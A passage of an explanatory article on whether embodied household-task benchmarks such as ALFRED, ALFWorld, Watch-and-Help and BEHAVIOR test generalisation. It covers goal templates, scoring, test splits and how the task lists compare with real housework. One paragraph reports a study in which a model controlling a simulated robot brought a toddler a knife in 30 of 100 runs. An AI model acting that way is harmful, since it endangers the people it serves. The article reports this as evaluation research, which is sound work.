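# Do embodied household-task benchmarks test generalisation? How task distributions and goal templates shape what simulators measure

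## What a household-task benchmark is and what it can test

A household-task benchmark is a standard test in which an AI agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, does chores in a simulated home. Researchers call the field embodied AI because the agent has a simulated body, with a position in a room, a view of it and a way to handle objects. The best-known tests include ALFRED, ALFWorld, Watch-and-Help and BEHAVIOR, and their chores range from rinsing a mug to packing lunches. Researchers use simulation because a simulated robot can't damage real objects and every laboratory can run exactly the same test. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) adds that trials on physical robots take so much time and produce such noisy results that it is hard to compare methods carefully.

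People want household-task benchmarks to show whether an agent can do housework, but the benchmarks are much less open-ended than housework itself. Many generate thousands of episodes from a short list of goals, so the meaning of a score depends on how the test chores differ from those the agent practised.

### How a simulated chore runs

The example throughout will be the chore "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", which *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses to explain its scoring.

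The chore takes place in a simulator, a program that tracks the state of every object in a room (where it is, whether it is open or shut, hot or cold, whole or sliced) and draws the view from the agent's camera. ALFRED's simulator, AI2-THOR, has 120 rooms, including 30 kitchens. At the start of an episode, it loads a kitchen, places the objects at random in plausible locations (a fork can start in a drawer, but an apple can't), and puts the agent somewhere on the floor. The agent receives the instruction and a stream of images, but not the location of the potato.

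At each step, the agent picks one of 13 actions. Five move the agent or turn its camera, seven handle objects (Pickup, Put, Open, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Slice), and one ends the episode. To handle an object, the agent must also mark the pixels where it sees that object. The simulator then carries out the action.

The chore is longer than it sounds: successful demonstrations in ALFRED average 50 actions. Shridhar and colleagues paid online workers to watch a successful run and write down the steps: go to the table, pick up the knife, slice the potato, put the knife down on the counter, go back and pick up a slice, heat it in the microwave, and carry it to the counter. An episode also ends if the agent passes 1,000 steps or fails at more than 10 actions, for example by walking into walls.

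### How the simulator decides whether the chore is done

The simulator, rather than a person, checks the result using predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the simulated world. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text version of ALFRED's chores, describes one moment in a kitchen with the predicates at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave), closed(microwave) and openable(microwave). When the agent opens the microwave, the program replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave). *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 100 household activities, bases each predicate on the simulated physical state. For example, the program checks the apple's simulated thermal state to decide whether cooked(apple) is true.

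A goal condition is a predicate, or a combination of them, that must hold at the end for the chore to count as done. The potato chore has four. Suppose an agent slices the potato and moves a slice to the counter, but never heats it:

| Goal condition | Holds at the end? |
|---|---|
| A potato is sliced | Yes |
| A potato slice is hot | No |
| A potato slice rests on a counter top | Yes |
| The hot slice and the slice on the counter top are the same slice | No |

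The agent has met two of the four conditions, so its goal-condition score is 50%. Its task success is 0, because task success requires all four. Without the last condition, an agent could pass by leaving a hot slice in the microwave and putting a cold one on the counter. An agent's success rate is the share of episodes in which it meets every condition.

Success depends only on the final state. The agent can take any route to put any hot slice on any counter, and it still succeeds if it leaves the microwave door open. Shridhar and colleagues report a separate efficiency score, which multiplies the ordinary score by L\*/max(L\*, L), where L\* is the number of actions in the demonstration and L is the number the agent took, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half the credit.

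Partial credit helps distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, but it is somewhat unreliable because it depends on how the designers divide the goal into conditions. In ALFWorld, "put a hot potato on the countertop" has three goal conditions and no slicing, so an agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop earns one third. Skipping the same heating step in ALFRED's sliced version earns 50%. An agent can also earn credit by accident. Under ALFRED's definitions, if the potato happened to start on the counter, the agent would meet two of the four conditions as soon as it sliced it.

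The first ALFRED results show that a model can meet some goal conditions without using the instructions. In rooms absent from training, a model given full instructions met 7.1% of goal conditions, while a version given none met 6.6% by interacting with objects familiar from training. They completed 0.5% and 0.2% of the tasks, respectively. People who tried 100 of the same instructions with a keyboard and mouse succeeded in 91% of them, so the tasks were clear enough.

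BEHAVIOR's partial-credit score handles goals with several acceptable outcomes. If the chore is to put the sausages on one tray and the cherries on another, either tray can take the sausages. The program lists each acceptable outcome as a set of predicates, works out what fraction of each set is true, and keeps the highest:

Q = max over outcomes of (predicates true ÷ predicates required)

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition built on the benchmark, uses a partial-credit score of this kind under the name q-score.

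### Six things that can be new at test time

The potato chore comes from filling in a goal template, which is a goal with slots, in this case "put a heated OBJECT on a RECEPTACLE". (ALFRED calls a template a task type.) A task instance, or episode, fills the slots, here with a potato slice and a counter, and also specifies a kitchen and where the objects start. One template can produce as many episodes as needed. A benchmark's task distribution is its set of templates and how much each counts in the score.

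An agent trains on one set of episodes and is tested on another. The two sets can differ in any of six ways, listed here from least to most demanding.

1. Object positions. The agent has done this chore in this kitchen before, but now the potato is by the sink and the knife is in a drawer.
2. Rooms. The chore is the same and the kitchen is new. The agent has to find the microwave and the counter before it can use them.
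3. Objects. The agent has heated apples and bread and put them on counters, but no potato ever appeared in training.
4. Pairings of known parts. The agent has put hot potato slices on tables and hot apple slices on counters, but never a hot potato slice on a counter.
5. Goal templates. The agent has washed things, chilled things and moved things, but no training goal ever called for a heated object. It has to work out for itself that a trip to the microwave comes before the trip to the counter.
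6. Tasks drawn from real homes. Somebody says "could you get lunch going, those potatoes need using up". The request fits no template, nobody has written goal conditions for it, and a hot slice on a bare counter would probably annoy the person who asked.

ALFRED and ALFWorld report scores on two sets of test episodes, a seen split and an unseen split, named for whether their rooms appeared in training. ALFWorld's seen split repeats known combinations of template, object, receptacle and room, but changes where objects are, how many there are and how they look. For example, training might have three red pencils in a drawer, while the seen split has two blue ones on a shelf. The unseen split uses new rooms but keeps the same templates.

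Other benchmarks use the same words for something else. In RoboCasa365, a kitchen benchmark for robot control, an unseen task is one whose template is missing from the pretraining data. *Harness VLA* (2026), which tests agents on RoboCasa365, states that the word doesn't refer to whether the robot has met the scene. In one of their main experiments, Nasiriany and colleagues tested these unseen tasks in the kitchens set aside for pretraining. ALFRED's unseen split is nearly the reverse, with templates from training in new rooms.

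The six kinds of novelty also tend to occur together. ALFRED's new rooms contain familiar objects that look different, so a drop in score there could come from the floor plan or from the appearance of the microwave. New pairings of known parts, the usual test of compositional generalisation, are especially easy to mix in with other cases. Shridhar and colleagues give "put a watch in the safe" as an example of a goal that combines two things their ALFWorld agent had never seen together, but the unseen split may also contain familiar pairings, and a single average covers both.

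Some recent work distinguishes between new places, new objects and new tasks. *TESS* (2026) describes a test that keeps certain apartments, object categories and task types out of training. *From Failures to Supervision* (2026) sorts its test episodes by whether the task family appeared in training and whether the scene did. If an agent has trained on cleaning but not cooking, cleaning tennis balls in a new grocery store tests whether it can apply a known procedure in a new place, while cooking a kielbasa in a familiar house tests whether knowing the place helps it with a new procedure.

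Tasks from real homes are the hardest to put into a simulator because someone has to write the goal conditions. BEHAVIOR takes its activities from a survey of how Americans spend their time. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) instead uses short, loosely worded requests that leave the agent to infer what the person wants. However, the objects and their desired end states came from a language model, so these chores only approximate what a household might ask for.

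The list ranks tests by how far they depart from training, but this ranking does not predict scores. When ALFWorld's text agent trained only on chilling objects and putting them somewhere, it succeeded in 76% of episodes in familiar rooms and 91% in new ones (25 and 21 episodes, so luck may explain some of the difference). Small departures from training can also lower scores sharply. Srivastava and colleagues trained agents on simplified activities with a single goal condition. On the cooking activity, the score was 1.0 when the object always started in the same position, 0.66 when its position varied, and 0.265 when the object itself varied too. Those agents had trained with the variation, and presumably would have done worse if they had first encountered it during testing.

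Six is also a coarse count. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) start from one task, "put carrot on plate", and find 22 kinds of change, grouped by whether they affect the images, the instruction or the movements the robot has to make. They call the measurement of generalisation "the Wild West of modern robotics", since each research group tests its own selection. Even their list mostly leaves out changes specific to long chores, such as doing the steps in a different order. They also note that it is hard to establish what counts as new for a model trained on an enormous dataset. For example, a language model that has never trained on ALFRED may still have read many recipes that involve a microwave.

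### Three levels of action

"The agent heated the potato" can describe three quite different achievements.

At the level of text commands, the agent reads a description of the room and types something like "heat potato 1 with microwave 1". That one line is the whole of the heating. At the level of high-level skills, the agent works through Open, Put, Close and ToggleOn, and the simulator makes each of them happen. At the level of robot movements, the agent drives the machine itself. In BEHAVIOR this means setting 12 or more joints and wheels 30 times a second, so a ten-second reach for the microwave door takes 300 separate commands. An agent that works at either of the first two levels is a planning agent. A model that turns camera images directly into movements is a control policy. (The labels slide around in the literature. The ALFWorld paper calls Pickup a low-level action, which it is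 compared with "heat", but no simulated fingers have to close on anything.)

In ALFWorld, the same agent can attempt the same chores in text and in a visual simulator. An agent trained only on the template behind the hot potato task succeeded in 83% of text episodes set in new rooms. When its commands had to take effect in the visual simulator, it succeeded in 60% of episodes with perfect object recognition and instant travel, and in 16% with a real object detector and a route planner. For a single agent trained on all six of ALFWorld's templates, the figures were 35%, 26% and 10%. The text figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of eight training runs. Even so, most of the successes disappear in the visual simulator with the real detector and planner, for mundane reasons: the detector misses an object, the agent bumps into something, or a large pot that went into the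 microwave in text does not fit in the visual version.

What an agent must handle in a new room also depends on the level at which it acts. In text, a new room is a new list of furniture. The all-template agent's success rate fell from 40% in familiar rooms to 35% in new ones when it worked in text, and from 19% to 10% when it relied on its detector. It is fair to say that the agent generalises to new rooms in text, but the same claim is generous when it relies on its detector.

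Failing to carry out movements doesn't show that an agent plans badly, either. Srivastava and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on BEHAVIOR's 12 simplest activities. An agent that controlled the robot's movements met no goal conditions in any of them, and one that chose among ready-made skills such as "grasp" made progress in one. When the researchers switched off the physics, so that every skill worked, and let the second agent see the full state of the room, it reliably completed two activities and a large part of most others. It could therefore learn to choose the right next step in at least some of the activities.

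Those algorithms are old, but newer models show the same split between levels. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) reports that removing the camera images cut multimodal models' performance by 40% to 70% on low-level tasks but hardly changed it on high-level ones, so the high-level tasks barely tested vision. General-purpose models have since become much better at physical work. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, note that one of them, Astra, has beaten the best specialised robot models at manipulation. Their own experiments still found a wide gap between how models behave in writing and how they behave when controlling a robot. They put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the written versions. In the simulated ones they often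 misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 runs out of 100. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home, but the result suggests that written answers are a poor way to judge a robot.

If a planning agent finishes 80% of the episodes in ALFRED's unseen split, it can do tasks such as putting hot potato slices on counters in kitchens it has never entered, provided the simulator handles the gripping. The score doesn't measure whether the agent could handle a type of vegetable it has not encountered, a goal that fits none of the templates, or a vague request for lunch. Interpreting a score on any of these benchmarks requires knowing which of the six kinds of novelty it measures.

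## What ALFRED, ALFWorld and Watch-and-Help ask agents to do

ALFRED contains 25,743 written instructions describing 8,055 demonstrations. The demonstrations come from 2,685 combinations of chore and room, all generated from seven goal templates. An agent must therefore understand 25,743 phrasings but do only seven kinds of chore. ALFWorld and Watch-and-Help are also much smaller when counted by template.

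### ALFRED: seven templates in 120 rooms

| Template | Goal, with slots in capitals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Put an OBJECT on a RECEPTACLE | A watch on the coffee table |
| Pick Two & Place | Put two of an OBJECT on a RECEPTACLE | Two pencils in a drawer |
| Stack & Place | Put an OBJECT in a CONTAINER, and the container on a RECEPTACLE | A spoon in a bowl on the kitchen table |
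| Clean & Place | Put a cleaned OBJECT on a RECEPTACLE | A rinsed cloth on a rack |
| Heat & Place | Put a heated OBJECT on a RECEPTACLE | A hot potato slice on the counter |
| Cool & Place | Put a cooled OBJECT on a RECEPTACLE | A cold lettuce slice on the counter |
| Examine in Light | Hold an OBJECT by a lit lamp | A book by the bedside lamp |

Six of ALFRED's seven task types end with an object in the right place. They differ mainly in what the agent does before that, and their steps also overlap. ALFRED scores eight kinds of step (going somewhere, picking up, putting down, heating, cooling, cleaning, slicing and switching on), and a task has 7.5 steps on average.

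Variety comes from the slots, which draw on 58 classes of object, 26 classes of receptacle and 120 rooms. Some classes also come in many versions, including 30 different apples. In full, the potato chore looks like this:

Heat & Place: OBJECT = potato, RECEPTACLE = counter top, ROOM = kitchen 8

ALFRED's 2,685 combinations overstate the number of different chores, because the room is one of the slots and the same chore in another kitchen counts as another combination. There are about 22 combinations per room. Each has three generated demonstrations, with the agent and the objects starting in different places.

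The program that chose ALFRED's combinations avoided whatever was over-represented so far, rather than matching how often people do each chore. If apples had come up more often than plungers, the next chore was more likely to involve a plunger. This was meant to stop an agent from scoring well by ignoring the instruction and doing the most common chore. It's a sensible precaution, but it also produces chores that hardly anyone would ask for. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for language models that plan chores, reprints some of ALFRED's instructions. They include putting a chilled bowl in the microwave, a microwaved potato in the sink, and chilled, sliced cabbage in the bin.

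A planning program produced ALFRED's demonstrations. It was given the location of everything in the room and the effect of every action, information the agent doesn't get. The researchers discarded an episode if the program couldn't find a plan, or if the simulated agent hit a wall or opened a door onto itself while carrying the plan out. A planner published in 2001 can therefore solve every chore in ALFRED when it has complete information. Most of the difficulty for an agent is in understanding the instruction and in finding and recognising objects.

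At least three online workers described each ALFRED demonstration, and they often disagreed. After watching the same two pencils go into the same piece of furniture, one worker called it a cabinet, one a drawer and one a stand. Of three workers who watched a cloth being washed and put on a rack, one wrote only "Clean a red cloth", leaving out where it should end up. Other workers then compared the three descriptions of each demonstration, and the researchers replaced any that a majority picked as the odd one out. The varied descriptions make the language realistically messy, but they don't add any chores, because all three go with the same goal conditions. The vocabulary also levels off quickly. When Shridhar and colleagues collected up to six descriptions of some demonstrations, each one after the third added fewer than ten new words on average.

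ALFRED keeps 12 of its 120 rooms out of training, but all of its task templates appear in training. Four of these rooms make up the unseen validation set, which developers use to check a system while building it, and the other eight make up the unseen test set. The 1,529 instructions in the unseen test set cover only those eight rooms, or about 190 instructions per room.

### ALFWorld: six templates and no knife

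ALFWorld uses six of ALFRED's seven templates. It omits Stack & Place because that template needs portable containers, and it also omits every task that involves slicing.

They also dropped the step-by-step instructions, so the agent receives only a goal. A program writes the goals from two sentence patterns per template. For heating, the patterns are "put a hot OBJECT in RECEPTACLE" and "heat some OBJECT and put it in RECEPTACLE". With the slots filled, the second becomes:

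heat some POTATO and put it in COUNTERTOP

Twelve patterns, some of them ungrammatical once filled, cover every training goal. (The researchers also tested the agent on goals that people had written for ALFRED, and it succeeded less often.)

| Template | Training episodes (share) | Test episodes in unseen rooms (share) | Test episodes in seen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Two & Place | 813 (23%) | 17 (13%) | 24 |
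| Pick & Place | 790 (22%) | 24 (18%) | 35 |
| Clean & Place | 650 (18%) | 31 (23%) | 27 |
| Cool & Place | 533 (15%) | 21 (16%) | 25 |
| Heat & Place | 459 (13%) | 23 (17%) | 16 |
| Examine in Light | 308 (9%) | 18 (13%) | 13 |
| Total | 3,553 | 134 | 140 |

ALFWorld tests planning more than ALFRED does because it leaves out the steps, so the agent isn't told that heating a potato involves a microwave. But an agent trained on the full set can learn this from 459 heating episodes, and the same procedure works in all 23 heating episodes in the unseen rooms.

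The mix of templates also changes between training and testing. Pick Two & Place falls from 23% of training episodes to 13% of unseen ones, while Clean & Place rises from 18% to 23%. An overall success rate on the unseen rooms therefore gives more weight to washing objects and less to fetching pairs of them than the training mix would, and this difference isn't based on anything about housework.

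### Watch-and-Help: five activities made of 30 predicates

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) has no written instructions. It is designed to test whether one agent can work out what another is trying to do and then help. In the Watch stage, an agent called Bob sees a recording of another agent, Alice, doing a chore. In the Help stage, Alice starts the same chore in a different apartment and Bob has to help her finish it as quickly as possible. The episode fails if they haven't finished within 250 steps.

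The goal is a list of predicates with a number attached to each. Here is one, with the slots in capitals:

ON(PLATE, dinner table): TWO
ON(WINE GLASS, dinner table): ONE

Any two plates and any wine glass will do. A goal has between two and eight predicates, and outside the test-2 set they all come from the list for a single activity:

| Activity | What the goal can include | Predicates available |
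|---|---|---|
| Set up a dinner table | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses on the dinner table | 4 |
| Put groceries away | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine in the fridge | 7 |
| Prepare a meal | The same food and drink, plus a coffee pot, on the dinner table | 8 |
| Wash dishes | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses in the dishwasher | 4 |
| Read a book | Alice holding a book, Alice sitting on the sofa, and snacks or drinks on the coffee table | 7 |

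Watch-and-Help's activities are less varied than their names suggest. Of the 30 predicates, 28 require putting an object on or in a piece of furniture. Preparing a meal involves no cooking, and dishes count as washed once they are in the dishwasher, even if it is never turned on. In ALFRED's terms, nearly all of the benchmark is Pick & Place repeated several times, with 12 kinds of object and four destinations. Choi and colleagues, who adapted the benchmark, found its activities about equally complex because they generally require finding several objects and putting them somewhere.

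What Watch-and-Help does have is a large number of combinations, and a later version makes them easy to count. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, had the helper watch and help at the same time, and they wrote out each goal as a template. The one for the dishwasher is "put N objects in the dishwasher", where N runs from 3 to 7 and each object is a fork, a plate, a water glass or a wine glass. There are (N+3)(N+2)(N+1)/6 ways to choose N objects from four kinds when repeats are allowed, so the number of different goals is:

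20 + 35 + 56 + 84 + 120 = 315

The template for stocking the fridge also has four kinds of object and gives another 315 possible goals. Setting the table has 12, preparing a meal has 18, and getting snacks has one. That makes 661 goals in total, of which 630 are to load the dishwasher or the fridge.

Whether 661 is a meaningful count of goals depends on what the test is for. Three forks and four forks are different goals in a test of goal inference, because the helper has to work out how many Alice wants. But goals that differ only in number add very little to a measure of how many household chores an agent can do, since an agent that can put three forks in a dishwasher can presumably put in a fourth.

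The original benchmark has 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. In test-1, every goal belongs to a single activity, but its exact combination of predicates never appeared in training. For example, an agent might train on goals that pair plates with wine glasses and plates with forks, then be tested on a goal that pairs forks with wine glasses. In test-2, each goal mixes predicates from two activities, such as putting groceries in the fridge and washing dishes, which no training goal does. The researchers' goal-inference model did considerably worse on test-2 than on test-1.

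Test-2 is better described as a demanding test of new pairings than as a test of new goal templates, though this is debatable. If "wash dishes" is a template, then a goal that is half dishes and half groceries fits none of the templates in training. But the agent has practised every part of that goal, and loading the dishwasher is the same task whether or not there is also an apple to put away. A new template would require something that no training goal called for, such as wiping the table.

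The two stages also test different things. The released code for *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) includes seven apartments, five for training and two used only to test the Help stage. The Watch recordings all come from the five training apartments. Scores for inferring Alice's goal therefore reflect new combinations in familiar apartments, while scores for helping her reflect new combinations and new apartments at once. If Bob helps badly, he may have misread the goal or failed to find an object he needed. The researchers partly separate these causes by also testing Bob with the true goal.

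### Which kinds of novelty the splits test

| Split | New at test time | Carried over from training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFRED, seen | Object positions, wording of instructions | Rooms, templates |
| ALFRED, unseen | Rooms, object positions, appearance of objects, wording | Templates |
| ALFWorld, seen | Object positions, numbers and appearance | Rooms, templates, pairings of object and receptacle |
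| ALFWorld, unseen | Rooms, some pairings | Templates |
| Watch-and-Help, test-1 | Combinations of predicates; apartments in the Help stage | Activities, individual predicates |
| Watch-and-Help, test-2 | Combinations that span two activities; apartments in the Help stage | Individual predicates |

These splits cover three of the six kinds of novelty: object positions, rooms and, to varying degrees, pairings of known parts. None is designed to test a new kind of object or a new goal template, and none uses tasks from real homes. A researcher could use ALFRED's data to test generalisation to a new template by training on six of its seven templates and testing on the other, but the official splits don't do this.

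ALFRED and ALFWorld also leave new pairings to chance, and ALFWorld doesn't report how many of the unseen episodes contain one. Of the three, only Watch-and-Help guarantees a new combination in every test goal.

### How later researchers reuse and narrow the sets

Newer papers often report results on these benchmarks after changing what they contain, and most of the changes make the set smaller.

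For LoTa-Bench, Choi and colleagues removed Pick Two & Place from ALFRED and set every number in the Watch-and-Help goals to one, because their planner couldn't tell two objects of the same kind apart. "Two plates and a wine glass" becomes "a plate and a wine glass", which removes most of the combinations that came from varying the counts. They also removed Alice from Watch-and-Help, so the agent works alone, and replaced "read a book" with "prepare snacks", since a robot has no need to sit and read. They made one chore more realistic by requiring the agent to switch the dishwasher on. Most of their ALFRED experiments used 208 episodes, all from rooms that appear in the training set, and the planner knew where every object was.

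Watch-and-Help had no instructions, so it paid online workers to write some. It collected 1,000 and kept 611, discarding the rest because the workers had misread the goals. At least one mismatch may remain, since an example in the paper pairs an instruction about a cupcake and an apple with a goal that requires juice and an apple. The workers wrote from lists of goal conditions, so their instructions typically spell out more than most people would at home, as in "Robot, please put the pancake and pudding on the kitchen table".

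LoTa-Bench tests language models that have had no training on ALFRED, but its standard prompt contains one worked example for each template, six for ALFRED and five for Watch-and-Help. When a model has to plan how to heat a potato, the prompt already includes a complete list of steps for heating something else.

EmbodiedBench uses 300 ALFRED episodes and sorts them into six groups by the ability they are meant to test, such as common sense, spatial awareness or handling a long task. The groups help readers distinguish a model that fails only on long tasks from one that fails on everything. But they mix episodes from ALFRED's existing templates and add no household activities beyond those templates.

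The most drastic cut is in Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), *AgentSpec*, a June 2026 study of how memory, reasoning and self-correction modules work together in an agent. Its version of ALFRED has seven tasks, one for each template:

- place a bat on the bed
- put two pillows on the sofa
- put a heated apple in the fridge
- cool some bread and put it on the countertop
- clean a mug and put it on the coffee machine
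- examine a pencil under a desk lamp
- put a box containing keys on a chair

The agent also receives a list of the objects it can see within 1.5 metres, which makes recognising them easier. The test set covers every template, but with only one task each, it can't show whether an agent has learned to heat things in general or only managed to heat one apple. Each task also accounts for 14 percentage points of the success rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power kept some of their test sets small and that chance may have affected individual results. They are studying which modules work well together, and ALFRED is one of four benchmarks they use, so the small set matters less than it would in a study of household ability.

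*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, August 2026) tests an agent on all 134 of ALFWorld's unseen episodes and on 200 problems in VirtualHome, the simulator behind Watch-and-Help. The VirtualHome problems come from four families of goals: putting objects in a dishwasher, a microwave or a fridge, and preparing food. The agent first explores the room to find the objects it needs, then searches for a plan using a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Depending on the size of the language model, it succeeded in 90.3% to 97.8% of the ALFWorld episodes and 94.5% to 99.5% of the VirtualHome problems.

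The best ALFWorld score leaves only three failures in 134 episodes, so a better agent could score only slightly higher on this set. The chores are also short at this level of action. With the largest model, successful plans averaged 8.0 actions in ALFWorld and 6.4 in VirtualHome. A rule-based program translates the benchmark's own goal annotation into a formula for the planner, so the score doesn't depend on understanding how a person would phrase the request. These results are strong evidence that an agent can find objects and plan known kinds of chore in new rooms, but they provide no evidence about chores for which nobody has written the goal formula or described the actions.

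### Why the designers used so few templates

The main practical advantage of templates is automatic checking. A researcher defines success once for "put a heated OBJECT on a RECEPTACLE", and the simulator can then apply that definition to every matching combination of object, receptacle and kitchen. Choi and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of language-model planners relied on people to judge the plans, which was slow and expensive, and often used custom environments that other groups couldn't easily reproduce.

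Automatic checking doesn't require a short list, though. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a robot and a person share chores in a simulated house, has 100,000 instructions across 60 houses. Language models generated the instructions and the code to check them, and simulation filtered out tasks that didn't fit the house. Some of the instructions specify the order of steps or where objects should go relative to each other, which ALFRED's templates can't express. The drawback is that language models can write faulty checks as well as faulty instructions, so someone has to look for errors in both. Many of the instructions also describe the same kinds of chore, as do many of ALFRED's 25,743, and much of PARTNR still consists of moving objects around a house.

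Templates also make training material easier to produce. ALFRED's planner generated 8,055 demonstrations without anyone controlling the agent. For ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert that splits Heat & Place into six steps: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the receptacle, and put the object there. Because the expert is a program, it can supply the right next action even after the agent makes a mistake, and the agent could learn from it over tens of thousands of episodes, which would be impractical with a human teacher. Shridhar and colleagues found the rules fairly easy to write, but each new template would need its own.

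Puig and colleagues showed eight people videos of Alice, controlled sometimes by the planner and sometimes by a person, and asked whether she behaved like a human with the same goal. On a five-point scale, the planner averaged 3.38 and the human controllers 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 12 people took Alice's place and worked with three versions of Bob over 90 trials. The three versions ranked in the same order as they had with the planner. Both samples are small, but the results suggest that a programmed Alice is a reasonable stand-in for a person. Neither experiment tested whether the goals are realistic, because the researchers told the participants what to achieve.

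Repetition also makes it easier to diagnose where agents fail. Because the same steps recur throughout ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues could score each step separately and compare the results, which would have been much harder with 8,055 unrelated chores. They replayed the demonstration up to a given step, then let the agent take over. In unseen rooms, one of their early models scored 89% on heating but only 21% on picking things up. They explain that microwaves look much the same from one kitchen to the next, while the objects to pick up vary.

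These are all good reasons for building the benchmarks this way, given what the designers wanted to study. ALFRED tested whether agents could connect language and vision to actions, and Watch-and-Help tested whether they could infer goals and cooperate. Neither purpose requires a representative sample of housework. But it is a mistake to read a high score as a sign that an agent can run a household, because a program that picks a plunger when apples have come up too often is not designed to match what people do at home.

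## How BEHAVIOR's activities compare with what people do at home

Unlike ALFRED and Watch-and-Help, BEHAVIOR started from surveys of household life. BEHAVIOR-100, from 2021, has 100 activities taken from a survey of how Americans spend their time. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000, most of which were chosen by asking people what they would like a robot to do. Both lists reflect housework much more closely than ALFRED's chores do. But the surveys mainly influenced which activities went on the list, and an average score over the list gives no extra weight to the chores people spend the most time on.

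### BEHAVIOR-100: activities from a time diary

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) covers about 6,100 people aged 15 or over, one from each household. Interviewers phone them and ask them to go through the previous day, activity by activity, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. If someone did two things at once, the interviewer usually records only the main one, so folding laundry in front of the television may count as watching television.

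Srivastava and colleagues chose 100 of the more than 2,200 activities in the survey. They wanted activities that covered many subjects, from cleaning to repairs, and that changed objects in many ways. The activities also had to work in the simulator, which ruled out any that took place outdoors, involved other people or animals, or depended heavily on cloth or liquids.

The BEHAVIOR paper concludes that its 100 activities are distributed similarly to all the survey activities a simulator can handle, based on a chart comparing the two sets by survey category. The chart is a reasonable check that no large category is missing, but it appears to count kinds of activity rather than hours or the number of people who do them. Choosing activities for variety also conflicts with choosing them in proportion to how much people do them. For example, putting away Christmas decorations, putting away Halloween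 decorations, and washing pots and pans each take one of the 100 places.

BEHAVIOR-100 also represents only the housework that simulators could handle in 2021, which leaves out a lot. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that over half of its 1,000 activities would be impossible to simulate without liquids, cloth and soft objects. Li and colleagues, several of whom also built BEHAVIOR-100, describe that benchmark's activities simply as "selected by researchers".

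### BEHAVIOR-1K: asking people what they want

For BEHAVIOR-1K, the researchers took 540 activities from American, European and multinational time-use surveys. They added titles from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, because some chores matter to people but are too rare to show up in a time diary. Then they removed everything that their simulator or their language for writing goals couldn't handle:

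| Reason for removal | Example |
|---|---|
| Needs physics or chemistry the simulator lacks | Steaming clothes |
| Involves creating or consuming media | Reading a book |
| Takes more than a day | Drying seeds overnight |
| Depends on a sense other than sight | Sweetening food |
| Needs a very precise arrangement | Setting up a nativity scene |
| Depends on a branded product | Spraying Windex |
| Involves other people or live animals | Asking for a raise |

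Removing duplicates and adding the BEHAVIOR-100 activities left 2,090 activities. At most 640 of these could have come from the time-use surveys, so at least 1,450 came from WikiHow.

The survey had 1,461 respondents, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. (An earlier poster about the benchmark, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), reported 1,412 respondents and 1,990 activities.) Each respondent rated a batch of 50 activities from 1 to 10 on "how much you want a robot to do this activity for you", and every activity received 50 ratings. The researchers repeated four questions in each batch and rejected people whose answers were too inconsistent. Replacing "robot" with "assistant" or "automation" made no significant difference.

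Average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor received the highest ratings and games the lowest. The final list consists of the 909 highest-rated activities plus 91 from BEHAVIOR-100.

Stanford, where the project is based, is somewhat generous on both counts when it describes the 1,000 as activities "that people actually spend time on and want help with". A WikiHow article shows that somebody wanted instructions for an activity, but not that people spend much time on it. The list includes cleaning a saxophone, for example. The benchmark also kept nearly half of the 2,090 candidates, whose average rating was only 5.16, so people were probably lukewarm about getting help with the activities near the cut-off.

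Survey respondents also never rated the activities that were removed beforehand, so the results can't show how much they want a robot to steam their clothes, for example.

The respondents were not typical either. They all came from the United States, and only 43% were women, although women do about 60% of household work there. That share is calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*, which reports a daily average of 2.38 hours for women and 1.58 for men in 2025. Only 6% of respondents reported a disability. Li and colleagues acknowledge these biases and suggest later surveys of disabled and older people, who may have the most to gain from a household robot.

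Some of the "household" activities also take place outside the home. Of the 50 simulated scenes, 23 are houses, some with gardens. The other 27 are shops, offices, restaurants, schools, hotels and halls, where the activities include buying a good avocado and distributing T-shirts at an event.

### From the name of a chore to a simulated task

Before a simulator can run an activity such as "assembling gift baskets", somebody has to define what goes in the baskets, where everything starts and when the job is done. In BEHAVIOR, paid freelancers without programming experience do this, so that the definitions don't reflect only the researchers' ideas. A freelancer picks the rooms and objects, with suggestions drawn from how-to articles, and snaps together blocks that stand for statements such as "the candle is on the table". Software translates the blocks into BDDL, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition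 Language. BEHAVIOR-100 has two definitions of each activity and BEHAVIOR-1K has one.

Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Tasks* gives the gift basket definition in full. It has three parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Objects | Four wicker baskets, four candles, four butter cookies, four Swiss cheeses, four bows, two tables, a floor and the agent |
| Initial conditions | The baskets are on the floor, the candles and cookies on one table, and the cheeses and bows on the other, all in a living room |
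| Goal conditions | Each basket holds one candle, one cookie, one cheese and one bow |

The goal has four clauses of the same form. The one for candles is:

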